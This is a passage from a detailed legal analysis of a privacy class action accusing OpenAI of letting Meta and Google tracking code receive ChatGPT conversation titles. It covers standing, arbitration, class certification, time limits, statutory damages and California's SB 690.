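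*Smith* shows that an early dismissal is still possible, but the plaintiffs there accepted that Facebook's terms bound them, and the court found the wording clear. OpenAI would need both here. It may meet the first condition for the Facebook and Google policies, if Couture does not dispute that she accepted them when she opened her accounts. The wording is the bigger obstacle, because Huff should leave consent for a later stage if a reasonable user could read the disclosures in more than one way.

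OpenAI could then use evidence it can't rely on now, such as records that may show whether Couture had an account, when she opened it and which notice was on the screen.

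## Standing, arbitration and the class

Even if no user agreed to the sharing, Couture may not be able to pursue the case in federal court or on behalf of other users. A federal judge can hear her claims only if the tracking harmed her personally. OpenAI's terms also send disputes to private arbitration, though the company does not appear to have used that option. To represent millions of other users, Couture must prove that their claims are similar enough for one trial.

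### What counts as an injury

The Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". A plaintiff has standing if she has a concrete injury of her own, the defendant caused it, and a ruling could remedy it. Losing money is a concrete injury, but people who sue over tracking code have usually lost none, so judges have to decide which less tangible harms are concrete enough.

A statute that lets people sue without a financial loss does not by itself give them standing in federal court, the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had put alerts in people's files warning that their names might match names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It sent reports with these alerts to outside businesses about 1,853 members of the class, who had standing because their injury resembled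 defamation, which courts have long recognized. The other 6,332 members lacked standing because TransUnion had not sent the misleading alerts in their files to any business during the period at issue. The Court compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer.

Couture is closer to the first group because she alleges that the topics of her questions reached Meta and Google. But she still has to identify a long-recognized harm similar to hers. Hua notes in *How Close Is Close Enough* (2026) that this can be difficult under privacy statutes, which have often created new and amorphous injuries.

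### *Popa v. Microsoft*

The Ninth Circuit applied *TransUnion* to website tracking in August 2025. Ashley Popa had browsed a pet supply store's website, where Microsoft's Clarity software recorded her mouse movements, clicks and the products she looked at. It also captured her street name, but not her house number or zip code. She sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law and for intrusion upon seclusion.

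In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Jed Rakoff held that Popa lacked standing because she had identified nothing embarrassing or otherwise private in what Microsoft's Clarity software collected. He compared the software to a store clerk who watches shoppers to see which aisles are popular. Popa argued that breaking a privacy statute always causes a concrete injury. Rakoff disagreed. He reasoned that the common law recognized four separate privacy torts rather than a general right to privacy, so a plaintiff has to show harm similar to the harm one of them addresses.

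Two of the four privacy torts are relevant to tracking. Public disclosure of private facts is a poor comparison for Couture because it requires publicity, and sending data to Meta's servers does not make it public. Some appeals courts require a plaintiff's harm to satisfy every element of the old tort, while others ask only whether it is the same kind of harm. Rakoff did not choose between these approaches. Intrusion upon seclusion is a safer comparison for Couture under either approach, because it does not require the intruder to tell anyone what he learned.

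*Popa* is a published decision, so Judge Huff has to follow it, but it leaves Couture some arguments for standing. Rakoff accepted that tracking might be offensive in cases "involving sensitive medical or financial information", and Couture says she asked ChatGPT about both subjects. He also distinguished *Internet Tracking*, where the Ninth Circuit had found standing for people who alleged that Facebook tracked them across the internet after they logged out and compiled their browsing, however sensitive, into profiles. Couture similarly alleges that Meta and Google add ChatGPT topics to the data they use for targeting, though she describes tracking on only one website.

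Press accounts of OpenAI's motions do not mention standing. Huff has to consider it anyway, because the parties cannot waive it. In *Popa*, only the pet store raised the issue, but the trial judge dismissed the case against Microsoft as well.

### How specific Couture has to be

The original complaint has one sentence about what Couture typed. In it, Bursor & Fisher name health and finances as subjects but do not mention a condition, debt, date or conversation title.

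Huff could infer that if the code sent a title about the Super Bowl, it also sent titles about Couture's questions. But that doesn't show what those titles revealed, and Meta would learn very little from one as vague as "Health Question."

Plaintiffs with more detailed allegations have lost. In *Timothee v. Meta Platforms*, people who had sought help from nonprofit food banks alleged that the Meta Pixel on the food banks' websites transmitted their addresses and their intention to get food assistance. Some said it also collected details about financial hardship, disability and how urgently they needed food. Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case in April 2026. According to Inside Class Actions, she held that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue the food banks because they had cited no authority treating the collection of this information, or the targeted ads that followed, as highly offensive.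 She did not think using a food bank's website was comparable to receiving welfare, which California law forbids disclosing.

The ruling is a serious problem for Couture because OpenAI is in the food banks' position, as the owner of a website with someone else's code on it. Needing free food is also more personal than most of what people ask a chatbot. Beeler also found that the plaintiffs had consented to Meta receiving the data by accepting Meta's policies, which supports OpenAI's argument about Couture's Facebook account. But her view of consent was influenced by her conclusion that the plaintiffs did not plausibly allege that Meta received anything sensitive. Couture could avoid both findings by describing a sensitive title that Meta received. Beeler let the food bank plaintiffs amend their complaint, and other judges may read the same facts differently.

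The BlueChew suit failed for a different reason. BlueChew sells treatment for erectile dysfunction online, so its patients' information was almost certainly sensitive. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled for Google and Meta in September 2025 because the plaintiffs had not supported their allegation that BlueChew shared *their* data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Meta Beat Consumer Lawsuit Over Drug-Data Collection* (2025). Couture has better evidence of how the code worked, but her recordings come from a test question about football.

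Judges dismissed three similar suits in the second half of 2026. In July, a California federal judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of using its Gemini assistant to track people's emails, chats and video calls. The plaintiffs had not specified what data Google accessed or what future harm they faced, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. By early October, another judge had dismissed a suit over Meta's code on the website of California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reported that the drivers had not shown that Meta got any "personal or embarrassing information", which is close to Rakoff's wording. Visitors to the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com had their tracking suit dismissed the same month, even though they said they had rejected cookies. The judge held that the data was not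 sensitive enough to make the injury concrete, according to Law360's *Crypto.com Beats Website Users' Tracking Suit, For Now*.

Couture could probably use the titles in her ChatGPT history to describe her chats as specifically as Jane Doe described her visit to Eating Recovery Center's website. That would make public the private matters she accuses OpenAI of disclosing, but she could ask Judge Huff to let her file the details under seal. OpenAI's publicity about health and money is no substitute for those details, because it concerns what other people ask.

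### Rulings that favor plaintiffs

Tracking suits can still proceed after *Popa*. The Ninth Circuit found standing in *Jones v. Ford Motor Co.* (2023), where drivers alleged that their cars had copied and permanently stored every text message and call log on their phones. Rakoff treated *Jones* as consistent with his opinion in *Popa* because the court had looked at what happened to the drivers. In January 2026, five months after *Popa*, judges also let the cases against the data brokers PubMatic and OpenX continue.

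In July 2026, a judge refused to dismiss a case accusing Shopify, which runs checkout pages for online stores, of secretly collecting shoppers' personal and payment details. The plaintiff had plausibly alleged that Shopify knowingly designed its system to gather the data, according to Law360's *Shopify Must Face Revived California Data Privacy Suit*. A federal judge can let a claim proceed only if the plaintiff has standing, so such rulings at least imply standing. But Rakoff warned against relying on decisions that assume standing without analyzing it.

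A chatbot user who identifies her own questions should have a better argument than Popa had. Shoppers know that a store clerk can see which products they look at, while a ChatGPT user seems to be alone with a machine. Since the Flo verdict, Couture can also point to a California jury that found a violation over similar data. Her original complaint does not yet show that her own titles were private. This weakness creates a considerable risk of dismissal, but it is also the one she can most easily fix.

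### Why a loss on standing may lead to state court

A dismissal for lack of standing means that a federal court cannot hear the claim, and it leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. Such a dismissal is normally without prejudice, and Couture could file again in California Superior Court because the Constitution's "cases" and "controversies" limit does not apply to state courts.

CIPA would help her there, because section 637.2 does not require a plaintiff to have suffered or faced actual damages. OpenAI could cite *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), in which the California Court of Appeal refused to let a job applicant sue over a defective background-check form that had not harmed him. But that case concerned a federal credit reporting statute, and the court recognized that a legislature can authorize suits by people who have not been harmed. The wording of section 637.2 suggests that California's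 legislature did so in CIPA.

Companies often move class actions from state to federal court. Doing so would be awkward for OpenAI, because the party that moves a case has to show that the federal court can hear it. OpenAI would have to argue that Couture was injured, even though it had already won a ruling that she was not. If it failed, the federal judge would send the case back to state court.

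Winning on standing could therefore leave OpenAI facing the same California claims before a judge who need not follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of California law. A ruling that the complaint fails to state a claim, or that Couture consented, would protect OpenAI better, which may explain why its motions emphasize consent.

### OpenAI's arbitration clause

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge or jury. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, OpenAI's terms require users to contact the company before starting any legal action and to arbitrate individually. The terms include a class waiver, so each user would have to bring her own claim. They also set rules for mass arbitration, in which thousands of people file similar claims at once, and name a provider equipped to handle it.

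OpenAI's terms have also let users opt out of arbitration by filling out a form within 30 days of creating an account or of a change to the clause. Nothing public indicates that Couture opted out. If she used ChatGPT without an account, it is unclear when her 30 days would have started. The clause binds her only if she accepted the terms, which depends on what ChatGPT's screens showed her.

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the arbitration clause. MLex, MediaPost and Shopifreaks all describe motions asking Huff to dismiss the case, and none mentions a request to send it to arbitration. OpenAI may have lost the right to arbitrate by waiting.

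*Morgan v. Sundance* (2022) is the leading case on when a company loses its right to arbitrate by litigating first. Robyn Morgan, who worked at a Taco Bell, sued the franchise's owner over unpaid overtime. The company moved to dismiss, answered the complaint and tried to settle. Nearly eight months after she sued, it asked the judge to send the case to arbitration. Lower courts had generally held that a company lost its right to arbitrate this way only if the delay harmed the other side. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected that condition because courts don't impose it for other contract rights. Courts should look instead at what the company knew and did.

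To decide whether a party has waived arbitration, the Ninth Circuit now asks whether it knew of its right to arbitrate and intentionally acted inconsistently with that right. OpenAI knows its own terms, since it is relying on them to argue that Couture consented. In *Newirth v. Aegis Senior Communities* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had acted inconsistently with its right by seeking a dismissal on the merits before asking for arbitration. OpenAI has filed two motions of that kind. A sentence in its papers reserving the right to arbitrate probably would not prevent waiver.

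If Huff certifies a class, OpenAI might still try to use the arbitration clause against the other users, who are not parties until then. But in *Hill v. Xerox Business Services* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that an employer, by its conduct in the case, had forfeited its right to arbitrate even with class members who were not yet parties.

OpenAI could also ask the court to enforce the class waiver without arbitration. That would be difficult in California, whose Supreme Court held in 2005 that many such waivers in consumer contracts are unenforceable. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law overrides California's rule when the waiver is part of an arbitration agreement, so OpenAI's argument would be much weaker without arbitration.

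OpenAI may have deliberately avoided arbitration. If a law firm signs up thousands of users, a company can owe large fees before any arbitrator hears a claim, and winning one arbitration does not prevent the next. In September 2026, Microsoft lost a bid to arbitrate an antitrust suit by ChatGPT users over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That result has little bearing on OpenAI's own rights, because ChatGPT users agree to terms with OpenAI, not Microsoft.

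### What Couture has to prove to represent a class

Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, Couture needs evidence, not just allegations, that the class is too large for everyone to sue together, that its members share legal or factual questions, that her claims are typical of theirs, and that she and her lawyers will represent them properly. To recover money for the class, she also needs evidence that the shared questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action is better than separate suits.

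The proposed class is large enough to certify, since Couture's lawyers estimate that it has millions of members. The hardest requirement to meet is predominance, which means that questions common to the class must outweigh individual ones. Whether OpenAI installed the Meta Pixel is a common question, but what Meta learned may differ from user to user.

| Difference between users | Why it matters |
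|---|---|
| Facebook login | People logged into Facebook sent Meta an unencrypted Facebook ID, while people who never had an account sent fewer cookies |
| Browser | Safari and Firefox may have withheld cookies that Chrome sent |
| ChatGPT account | Only people who entered an email address could have had a hashed version sent to Google |
| Consent | Users saw different notices and privacy policies, and some rejected cookies |
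| Subject | A title about a disease may injure someone, while a title about football may not |

The complaint itself describes the differences in cookies, and the LeakyLM results suggest that the type of ChatGPT account mattered too.

These differences led the Central District of California to deny class certification in *Lewis v. Magnite* on July 20, 2026. Magnite, an advertising platform, used a cookie to collect people's search terms, clicks, locations and visits to websites. According to Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026), the judge held that a CIPA violation does not automatically give anyone standing. The plaintiffs therefore needed a way to show, for the whole class at once, that Magnite had caused the kind of harm *Popa* requires. They had no way to show this, and they offered no evidence that Magnite collected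 information identifying people.

Mayer Brown, a law firm that defends companies, calls this one of the first decisions to use *Popa* against a class. Couture has stronger evidence of identification than Magnite's users had, because the recordings include a Facebook ID and a hashed email address. But she may have more trouble showing that the information was sensitive, since people ask ChatGPT about anything. Under *Flanagan*, even a trivial conversation can be confidential, so the subject of a conversation should not matter much to liability under section 632. But it does matter to standing, and *TransUnion* requires every class member who recovers damages to have standing. Someone who asked only about the Super Bowl could therefore have a valid California claim that a federal court cannot hear.

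A class may include some people who were not injured. In *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative v. Bumble Bee Foods* (2022), a price-fixing case about canned tuna, the Ninth Circuit allowed certification even though the defense's expert said the plaintiffs' statistical model could not show an effect on 28 percent of purchases. The *Magnite* judge distinguished *Olean*, where one model could address the whole market, because sorting injured web users from uninjured ones would have required examining each one.

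### Whether the same code is enough

Couture answers that the code treated everyone alike. Bursor & Fisher allege that transmissions to Meta and Google occur "in the same manner on each website where the technology is loaded". One trial could settle for the whole class whether a title counts as contents, whether the code copied it in transit and whether Meta was an outside listener.

The Flo verdict shows that this can work, but ChatGPT has no equivalent of the survey that everyone in that class had answered. A closer precedent is *Brown v. Google*, the private browsing case. In 2022 the judge refused to certify a class for damages because some users might have known about the data collection and continued anyway, but she did certify one to seek an injunction. Law360 reported that the Chrome users who won on consent in *Calhoun* later failed to get a class certified and chose to continue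 with individual claims.

Couture's lawyers have reserved the right to change their class definition, and they will probably need to. The broad version in the complaint's opening paragraph resembles the class that Beeler struck from *Timothee* before any evidence came in. The plaintiffs in that food bank case had proposed to represent everyone in the country who had used the websites in the past year, although many visitors would not have sent any of the information at issue. The formal definition in Couture's complaint is narrower, but applying it would require finding out whose data went to outside companies.

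Bursor & Fisher say that records held by OpenAI, Meta and Google will identify the class members. If Meta kept the titles it received with Facebook IDs, a computer could produce the list and might even sort the titles by subject. If Meta deleted the titles or never stored them, each user would have to show what she asked and which accounts she was logged into. A smaller class, such as Californians who were logged into Facebook when ChatGPT sent Meta a title about their health, would be easier to defend. Couture would have to belong to that class, so she would again have to say what she asked.

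If Huff refuses to certify any class, Couture can continue alone, but would be seeking thousands of dollars rather than damages for millions of people.

### Time limits

Since the class period has no dates, the time limits will largely determine how far back the claims go.

| Claim | Usual time limit | Covers conduct since, without an extension |
|---|---|---|
| ECPA | Two years from the first reasonable opportunity to discover the violation | May 13, 2024 |
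| CIPA, sections 631 and 632 | One year | May 13, 2025 |
| Invasion of privacy | Two years | May 13, 2024 |

Couture says she used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026, so her federal and invasion of privacy claims appear to be on time. Her CIPA claim has a shorter limit of one year, which California applies to suits under statutes that impose a penalty. That limit excludes roughly the first four months of her use unless she can rely on the discovery rule, under which the year starts when a plaintiff learns of the wrong or should have. California requires her to explain when and how she found out and why she could not have done so sooner, but the original complaint explains neither the discovery nor the delay.

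OpenAI could argue that its privacy policy should have alerted Couture to the tracking. The same policy would then support both the time limit defense and the consent defense, but consent requires clearer language. A vague sentence about vendors might be enough to make a user suspicious but not to show that she agreed.

The discovery rule raises another individual question for the rest of the class. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and someone who stopped using it in 2023 would need to show why she did not learn of the tracking earlier.

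Under *American Pipe v. Utah* (1974), filing a class action pauses the federal time limit for members of the proposed class, so they could still bring individual ECPA claims if Huff denies certification. Under *China Agritech v. Resh* (2018), they could not use the extra time to start another class action. In *Addison v. State of California* (1978), the California Supreme Court paused the time limit for plaintiffs who had sued promptly in federal court, lost on jurisdiction and then filed in state court. Couture could rely on *Addison* if Huff finds that she lacks standing, provided she refiles quickly.

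## Damages, injunctions and the bill to narrow the law

Both wiretap laws allow fixed damages that are modest for one person but add up to a very large total across millions of ChatGPT users, especially if a court treats every transmission as a separate violation. In 2025 and 2026, California's legislature considered exempting commercial tracking from CIPA, but it passed a much narrower law that does not affect Couture's claims.

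### What each law allows

Under Penal Code section 637.2, an injured person can recover $5,000 per violation or three times her actual damages, whichever is greater. Tripling helps only someone who lost more than about $1,667, and Couture does not allege such a loss.

The words "per violation" are fairly new. Justia's *2015 California Code* (2015) gives only "Five thousand dollars ($5,000)". Counsel Stack's *California § 637.2* (2026) has the longer wording and attributes the current text to a 2016 amendment. That amendment was part of a bill about secret recordings of health care providers. The bill followed the undercover videos of Planned Parenthood, so lawmakers were probably not thinking about tracking code.

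The federal formula is in 18 U.S.C. 2520(c)(2). A court may award the greater of these amounts:

- the plaintiff's actual damages plus any profits the violator made from the violation
- statutory damages of $100 for each day of violation or $10,000, whichever is more

Section 2520 also allows attorney's fees and, in appropriate cases, punitive damages. Bursor & Fisher ask for "$10,000 or $100 per day for each violation", which is more than the statute provides, because the statutory daily rate applies to each day of violation, however many violations happen that day.

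The law sets no fixed sum for Couture's invasion of privacy claim, so a jury would have to decide how much to award. In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco awarded some 98 million people about $425 million, a little over $4 each, in *Rodriguez v. Google*, a privacy case about data collected from apps after users had turned off a tracking setting.

### The arithmetic for one user and for a million

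The figures below are illustrations, not estimates of what OpenAI will owe. They assume that Couture's side proves every element and that no time limit applies.

Suppose a Californian asked ChatGPT 100 questions, each in a new conversation, and the code sent every title to both Meta and Google.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Damages under CIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that happened to one user | 1 | $5,000 |
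| All the titles one company received | 2 | $10,000 |
| Each question | 100 | $500,000 |
| Each title sent to each company | 200 | $1,000,000 |

The highest figure depends on the assumption that every question started a new conversation and so got its own title. If the same person asked her 100 questions in ten conversations, and the code sent each title once to each company, there would be 20 transmissions and $100,000 in damages. Reopening old chats could raise the number again.

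Federal damages grow much more slowly. If the 100 questions fell on 100 different days, the daily rate would produce $10,000, the same as the minimum. A 101st day would raise the total to $10,100. Someone whose topics went to Meta every day from January 1, 2025 until Couture sued on May 13, 2026 would have 498 days of violation, worth $49,800.

If each member of a subclass of one million Californians had one CIPA violation, damages would total $5 billion. At 200 violations each, they would total $1 trillion. Minimum federal damages would be $10 billion for every million people in the nationwide class.

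### How courts count violations

Section 637.2 does not define a violation, and no appeals court appears to have decided how to count violations when tracking code sends many reports about the same person. Plaintiffs sometimes claim damages for each website visit or each page view, according to *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) by Goodwin, a law firm that advises businesses.

Lawyers for Flo's users asked for only one $5,000 award per person, according to Bloomberg Law, although each woman had answered several questions. Couture's lawyers may do the same. A single award per person is easier to calculate for a class and to defend as proportionate, and with so many users it would still total billions of dollars.

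In suits over recorded telephone calls, lawyers commonly treat each call as a violation. The closest equivalent on ChatGPT would be a conversation, which would favor counting conversation titles over individual messages. Couture could then argue for doubling the count because two outsiders listened. OpenAI would reply that it added the code to its site once and that everything afterward was a single course of conduct. That reply fits the statute less well, because section 631 concerns the reading of a message and each message is different.

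Couture also brings claims under two CIPA sections, 631 and 632, over the same transfers. Winning both would not necessarily double the award, because courts are usually reluctant to compensate someone twice for one injury.

Federal law offers more authority. In *Smoot v. United Transportation Union* (2001), the Sixth Circuit held that the $10,000 covers all of a defendant's related violations against one person within a short period. The decision does not bind Judge Huff, but it fits the wording of section 2520, which already accounts for repeated violations by counting the days of violation.

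### Discretion to award nothing

Under section 2520(c)(2), a court "may" assess damages, while under the preceding paragraph, which covers certain private viewing of satellite television, it "shall" do so. Several appeals courts have concluded from this difference that a judge can refuse to award statutory damages even after finding a violation. In *Dorris v. Absher* (1999), the Sixth Circuit told judges to calculate the statutory amount first and then decide whether to award it. Under that approach, a judge must award the full sum or nothing, so a judge who thinks $10,000 is too much for the disclosure of a question about football cannot award $50 instead.

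This discretion is a real risk for Couture's federal claim. Judges consider how serious the violation was, whether it caused harm and whether the defendant profited. In 2016, Judge Phyllis Hamilton declined to certify a damages class in the case over Facebook's scanning of private messages, partly because she would have had to decide person by person whether to award damages.

California's section 637.2 has no comparable "may assess" language, so OpenAI would probably have to rely on constitutional limits to reduce an award under CIPA.

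### Constitutional limits on huge totals

The federal test for excessive penalties comes from a 1919 case, *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams*. A railroad had overcharged passengers 66 cents, and a state law allowed them to recover at least $50. The Supreme Court upheld a $75 award. It said a penalty violates due process only if it is so severe that it is wholly disproportionate to the offense and obviously unreasonable.

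That case was about a penalty for one overcharge. The Ninth Circuit's *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022) dealt with the total owed for a large number of violations. ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, had made 1,850,440 automated calls in violation of a federal telephone law. At the minimum of $500 per call, it owed $925,220,000. The Ninth Circuit held that in extreme cases the total can violate due process even if the amount per violation does not. It told the trial judge, who had thought due process applied only to the $500, to reconsider.

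The judge was to use factors from an earlier case about farm workers, including the award to each person, the total award, the defendant's culpability, awards in similar cases and whether the violations were substantive or technical. But *Wakefield* never led to a specific number. According to *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* (Klotz, 2024), a later ruling avoided the question.

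*Montera v. Premier Nutrition* gives a better idea of how far a judge might cut damages. A jury found that the company had deceived New Yorkers about Joint Juice, a drink sold for joint pain. Statutory damages of $550 for each of 166,249 purchases came to about $91 million, which the trial judge cut to $8.3 million, or $50 per purchase. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit sent the award back because the judge had not used the *Wakefield* factors. The court took no position on whether the award itself was unreasonable (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at 91 Million in Statutory Damages*, 2024), so the judge could reach the same figure again.

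Appeals courts disagree about the underlying rule. The Congressional Research Service (2022) reported that some courts have suggested only the penalty for each violation matters, and that the Supreme Court had not settled the question. Huff has to follow *Wakefield*.

OpenAI could also cite *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), in which the California Supreme Court considered a law that fined landlords $100 a day for cutting off a tenant's utilities. A trailer park owner owed $17,300 after 173 days. The court found that penalty excessive in his case, largely because the law gave judges no way to adjust the total to the circumstances. CIPA's $5,000 per violation is similarly rigid.

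An award of $1 trillion would almost certainly fail these tests, but $5 billion is a closer question. OpenAI would emphasize that nobody lost money and that it used common technology. Couture would answer that the legislature chose $5,000 because privacy violations rarely cause a measurable loss, and that a company should not pay less per violation because it has more users. A court would normally reach this dispute only after a verdict, so the risk of a huge award will affect any settlement talks before then.

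### What tracking cases settle for

Companies have settled tracking cases for a tiny fraction of the theoretical statutory damages. After the Ninth Circuit revived *Internet Tracking*, Facebook agreed in 2022 to pay $90 million and delete the data at issue. That was 73 cents for each of the roughly 124 million class members before lawyers' fees, though only people who filed claims were paid, and they received more. The Flo settlements totaled $59.5 million, also far below the full statutory damages.

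In *Brown v. Google*, the private browsing case, the class got no money. Google agreed in 2024 to delete or anonymize billions of records and to change what it told users, while individuals kept the right to sue for damages.

The Alliance for Legal Fairness, a business group, says that in 64 class actions over health care websites, the average class member recovered $17.67, while lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million per case. The group was lobbying to restrict such suits, so it had reason to choose an unflattering sample, but the figure still gives a sense of scale. At that average, OpenAI would pay one million Californians a total of $17.67 million, about 0.35% of the $5 billion in the illustration.

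### What an injunction could order

Section 637.2 lets a person sue to stop a violation, and section 2520 allows "equitable" relief, which includes injunctions. Bursor & Fisher ask Huff to bar OpenAI from misusing or disclosing users' private information. That request is vague, and an injunction has to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. A more specific order could:

- forbid OpenAI to send conversation titles to advertising companies
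- require it to get users' express consent before loading the code
- make it test the site periodically and report the results

OpenAI could comply with the first of these without giving up analytics, by blocking titles as Anthropic had done on Claude.

Getting Meta and Google to delete the data they already hold would be harder. Couture alleges in the complaint that they have not destroyed it and treats this as part of the lasting injury. An injunction generally binds only the parties, their agents and people acting together with them. Facebook and Google agreed to delete data in the earlier cases, but they were defendants in those cases and are not here. Huff could perhaps order OpenAI to request deletion, but OpenAI may have no power to compel it.

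### Whether Couture faces a continuing threat

A plaintiff seeking an injunction in federal court must show a threat of future injury, not only a past one. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police officers had put Adolph Lyons in a chokehold during a traffic stop. His claim for damages could continue, but the Supreme Court held that he could not seek an order against chokeholds because he had not shown a real and immediate threat that officers would choke him again.

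Couture therefore has to show that OpenAI's tracking is likely to affect her in the future. In the original complaint, she refers to a "continuing threat" but does not say that she plans to keep using ChatGPT. She could easily add that, but if she keeps typing private questions into a site that she believes is sharing them, OpenAI will say she has consented.

*Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018) offers a way around this problem. Jennifer Davidson had bought wipes labeled "flushable" and said they were not. The Ninth Circuit let her seek an injunction although she now knew about the alleged false labeling, because she wanted to buy the product again and could not trust the label. Couture could similarly say that she wants to ask ChatGPT about her health but cannot rely on what OpenAI says about privacy.

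OpenAI's removal of the trackers may also affect Couture's request for an injunction. Courts generally judge standing as of the start of a suit, and Bekos and colleagues saw ChatGPT sending titles to Meta during the two weeks around her filing. If OpenAI stopped later, the question is whether her request has become moot. A defendant that stops voluntarily must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to start again, which the Supreme Court called a heavy burden in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). OpenAI has not publicly explained why it removed the code, and its privacy policy of May 2026 still allowed some sharing with marketing partners. A binding promise not to send titles would help OpenAI more than the removal alone.

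Even then, an injunction is discretionary. Couture would have to show that money cannot repair the harm and that an order would serve the public interest. OpenAI could argue that money is enough because she is already asking for thousands of dollars per violation, but damages for past disclosures would not prevent new ones.

In practice, an injunction may be useful mainly in settlement. In the Facebook message-scanning case, users who could no longer seek damages as a class settled in 2017 for a short disclosure that Facebook had to keep on its help pages for a year. The Ninth Circuit approved the deal in 2020, reasoning that the users had given up little because their claims were weak.

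### Senate Bill 690 as first proposed

SB 690 began in February 2025 as a technical change to a law about ceremonies at a police memorial, according to the bill texts collected by CalMatters. Its Senate sponsor, Anna Caballero, soon replaced the text with an exemption from CIPA for any "commercial business purpose". The bill defined that term as processing personal information either to further a business purpose or in a way that consumers could opt out of under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA).

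That version would probably have ended Couture's CIPA claims had it applied to her case. It exempted commercial purposes from sections 631 and 632 and barred suits under section 637.2. The second half of the definition would have covered targeted advertising based on people's activity across websites, because consumers can opt out of it, even though it is not a "business purpose" under the CCPA. Her federal and invasion of privacy claims would have survived.

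The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which led the campaign for the bill, argued that a telephone law should not govern ordinary websites. *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports the group's claim that suits grew from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 some 18 months later. The group's examples include a bakery, a food bank and about 40 plumbing and heating companies that one lawyer had targeted. The group said the CCPA already lets people opt out of tracking and that the suits mainly benefited lawyers.

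Privacy, civil liberties and immigrant rights groups answered that people cannot opt out of surveillance they don't know about. They cited a CalMatters investigation that found California's health insurance exchange had sent information to LinkedIn about whether people were pregnant, blind or transgender. They also warned that the exemption would reach far beyond websites, to devices such as baby monitors and smart televisions.

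The committee largely agreed that the bill went too far. It noted in its analysis that the exemption was not limited to websites and could protect any secret recording with a commercial purpose. It called section 631 confusing for courts but still "a key protection", and said suits under it often involved real intrusions.

### The law that passed

In July 2026, Caballero agreed to limit the bill to section 638.51, which California added to CIPA in 2015. That section bans the unauthorized use of pen registers, devices that originally recorded the numbers dialed from a telephone. A pen register captures addressing information but not the contents of a communication. Plaintiffs had argued that trackers act as pen registers when they collect visitors' IP addresses, a theory that let them sue without showing that anyone read a message.

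The narrowed bill stops private plaintiffs from suing businesses under section 638.51 over websites and apps. It leaves civil enforcement to the state attorney general and does not make the tracking legal.

| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| June 3, 2025 | Senate passed the broad version | 35–0 |
| July 1, 2026 | Assembly privacy committee approved the narrowed version | 14–0 |
| August 28, 2026 | Assembly passed it | 66–0 |
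| August 28, 2026 | Senate accepted the Assembly's changes | 39–0 |
| September 30, 2026 | Governor Gavin Newsom signed it | |

The bill history in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) is the source for the two final votes. PPC Land's *California lawmakers pass SB 690 cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* (2026) gives the last Senate vote as 40–0.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to pending claims in suits filed within the previous two years, and Couture's suit falls within that period. But her original complaint has no claim under section 638.51, and press accounts of the amended version do not mention one. PPC Land's article wrongly suggests that the ChatGPT complaint relied on section 638.51 as well as section 631. Goodwin confirms that the law does not affect claims under sections 631 and 632 or the ECPA.

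If Huff decides that conversation titles are not contents, Couture might fall back on a claim that the cookies and web addresses were the kind of information a pen register collects. She could still plead that claim before January, but the new law would then end it unless she successfully challenged the retroactive clause.

Both sides could use the bill's history. Couture could argue that lawmakers considered exempting commercial tracking from sections 631 and 632 and chose not to. Courts give such arguments limited weight, because a legislature can drop a proposal for many reasons and the lawmakers of 2026 did not write the 1967 statute. OpenAI could cite the committee's admission that section 631 is hard to apply online, which would support applying the rule of lenity.

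Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reported that Newsom urged lawmakers to extend the ban to other website tracking claims. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, interpret this as a reference to section 631 and report that plaintiffs' firms are already moving to that section and the federal wiretap law. Any such change must wait for the next legislative session, according to the law firm BCLP's *Looks like pen register claims are dead*. Couture's case could still be pending by then, since the Flo suit took more than four years to reach a verdict. SB 690 shows that lawmakers are willing to cut off claims that people have already filed.
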